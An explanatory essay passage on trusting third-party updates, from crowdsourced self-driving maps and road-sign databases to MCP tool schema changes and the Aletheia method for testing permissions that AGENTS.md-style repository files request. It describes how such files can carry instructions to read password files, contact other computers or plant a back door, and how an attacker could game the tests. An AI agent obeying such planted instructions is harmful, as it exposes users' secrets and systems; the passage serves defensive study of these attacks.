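Waymo updates its maps with data from its own cars. Crowdsourced updates use data from many private vehicles, which is cheaper and covers more roads, but the quality varies. *CleanMAP* (Shaw, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to score how clearly each image shows the lane markings, taking account of blur, glare, rain and similar problems. It then ranks the small maps made from these images and merges the best ones, leaving out any that score more than 10 per cent below the top.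 Merging the best three gave an average error of 0.28 m, against 0.37 m for the baseline. The images in the final test all came from one car model in Beijing.

This filters out poor images but not deliberately misleading ones. If someone puts cones across an open lane and photographs them in good light, the picture should score well. Requiring several reports helps against honest mistakes, but less against one person with several accounts.

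An operator can limit the danger by applying the asymmetric rule to reports as well as observations. A report from the public could close a lane, but only the road authority or the operator's own staff could open one. A false report from the public would then cause a false refusal, not a false permission. False closures can be hard to remove, however, because once the fleet avoids a road, none of its cars pass by to discover that it is open. The operator therefore has to give each reported closure an expiry time or send a car to check.

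Templeton suggested that governments keep a database of all road signs, and that a new sign have no legal force, at least for robots, until the road crew had entered it. A car that followed the database could then never break the law by missing a new sign. But it could still cause a crash, because a driver on the cross street might expect it to obey a stop sign that nobody had entered yet.

For tools, the map is the tool's definition, which the operator of an MCP server can change at any time. A cautious client would treat each change as a proposal for the user to approve, but the agent could keep working in the meantime if every old call still works, as in many of the updates that Ameur and colleagues examined. The client would keep checking calls against the schema the user already approved, so the agent couldn't use new arguments yet. This protects only against changes to the schema, not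 against new code behind the tool.

Asking every user to renew their approval for every new argument would probably achieve little, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. A company could instead have one administrator review each change for all its staff, as ToolFence's reviewed manifest would allow.

### Repository rules that ask for permissions

A coding project often contains instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md, with directions for building and testing the software. These files can also include instructions to read a password file or contact another computer, so anyone who can edit the project can try to widen the agent's permissions, even if they are neither the user nor the allowlist's author.

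*Aletheia*, which tests permissions by removing them one at a time, was designed for these files. Shi and colleagues first have a language model translate a file into separate permissions, each naming an operation and its target, such as reading one archive or connecting to one address. In every run, the agent gets the same instructions and task and starts from a fresh copy of the project. A file that requests three permissions needs four runs, one with all of them and three that each lack one.

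Passing the task's tests without a permission shows that the permission was unnecessary only if removing it reduced what the agent could do. Permissions can overlap, so removing permission to read one document changes nothing if the agent may still read the whole folder. A successful run then doesn't show whether the task requires that document. The tests and the basic permissions for the task must also come from someone other than the file's author. Otherwise, an attacker could make an upload count as necessary by listing it as a required step.

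The result applies to one permission at a time. If a file requests two editing tools and either can do the job, each is unnecessary by itself, but the agent may fail if it loses both. A failed run also doesn't prove that the missing permission was needed, since the agent may have failed for another reason.

*Aletheia* measured its low error rates on one task, renaming a function, with one model, GPT-5.5. Few legitimate files need network access to rename a function, but a file that explains how to publish a release might. The false alarm rate could therefore be quite different with other tasks. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average, which is quick and cheap enough to repeat whenever the file changes.

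If one file in 1,000 were malicious and *Aletheia* still wrongly flagged 3 harmless files in 85, it would flag about 35 harmless files for each malicious one. A flag is therefore a reason for a person to read the file, and Shi and colleagues also warn against treating it as proof of malice. The method also misses an instruction to add a back door to a source file that the agent already has to edit for the task. The agent needs no extra permission to do this, so *Aletheia* has nothing to remove, and someone has to find the back door in the code.
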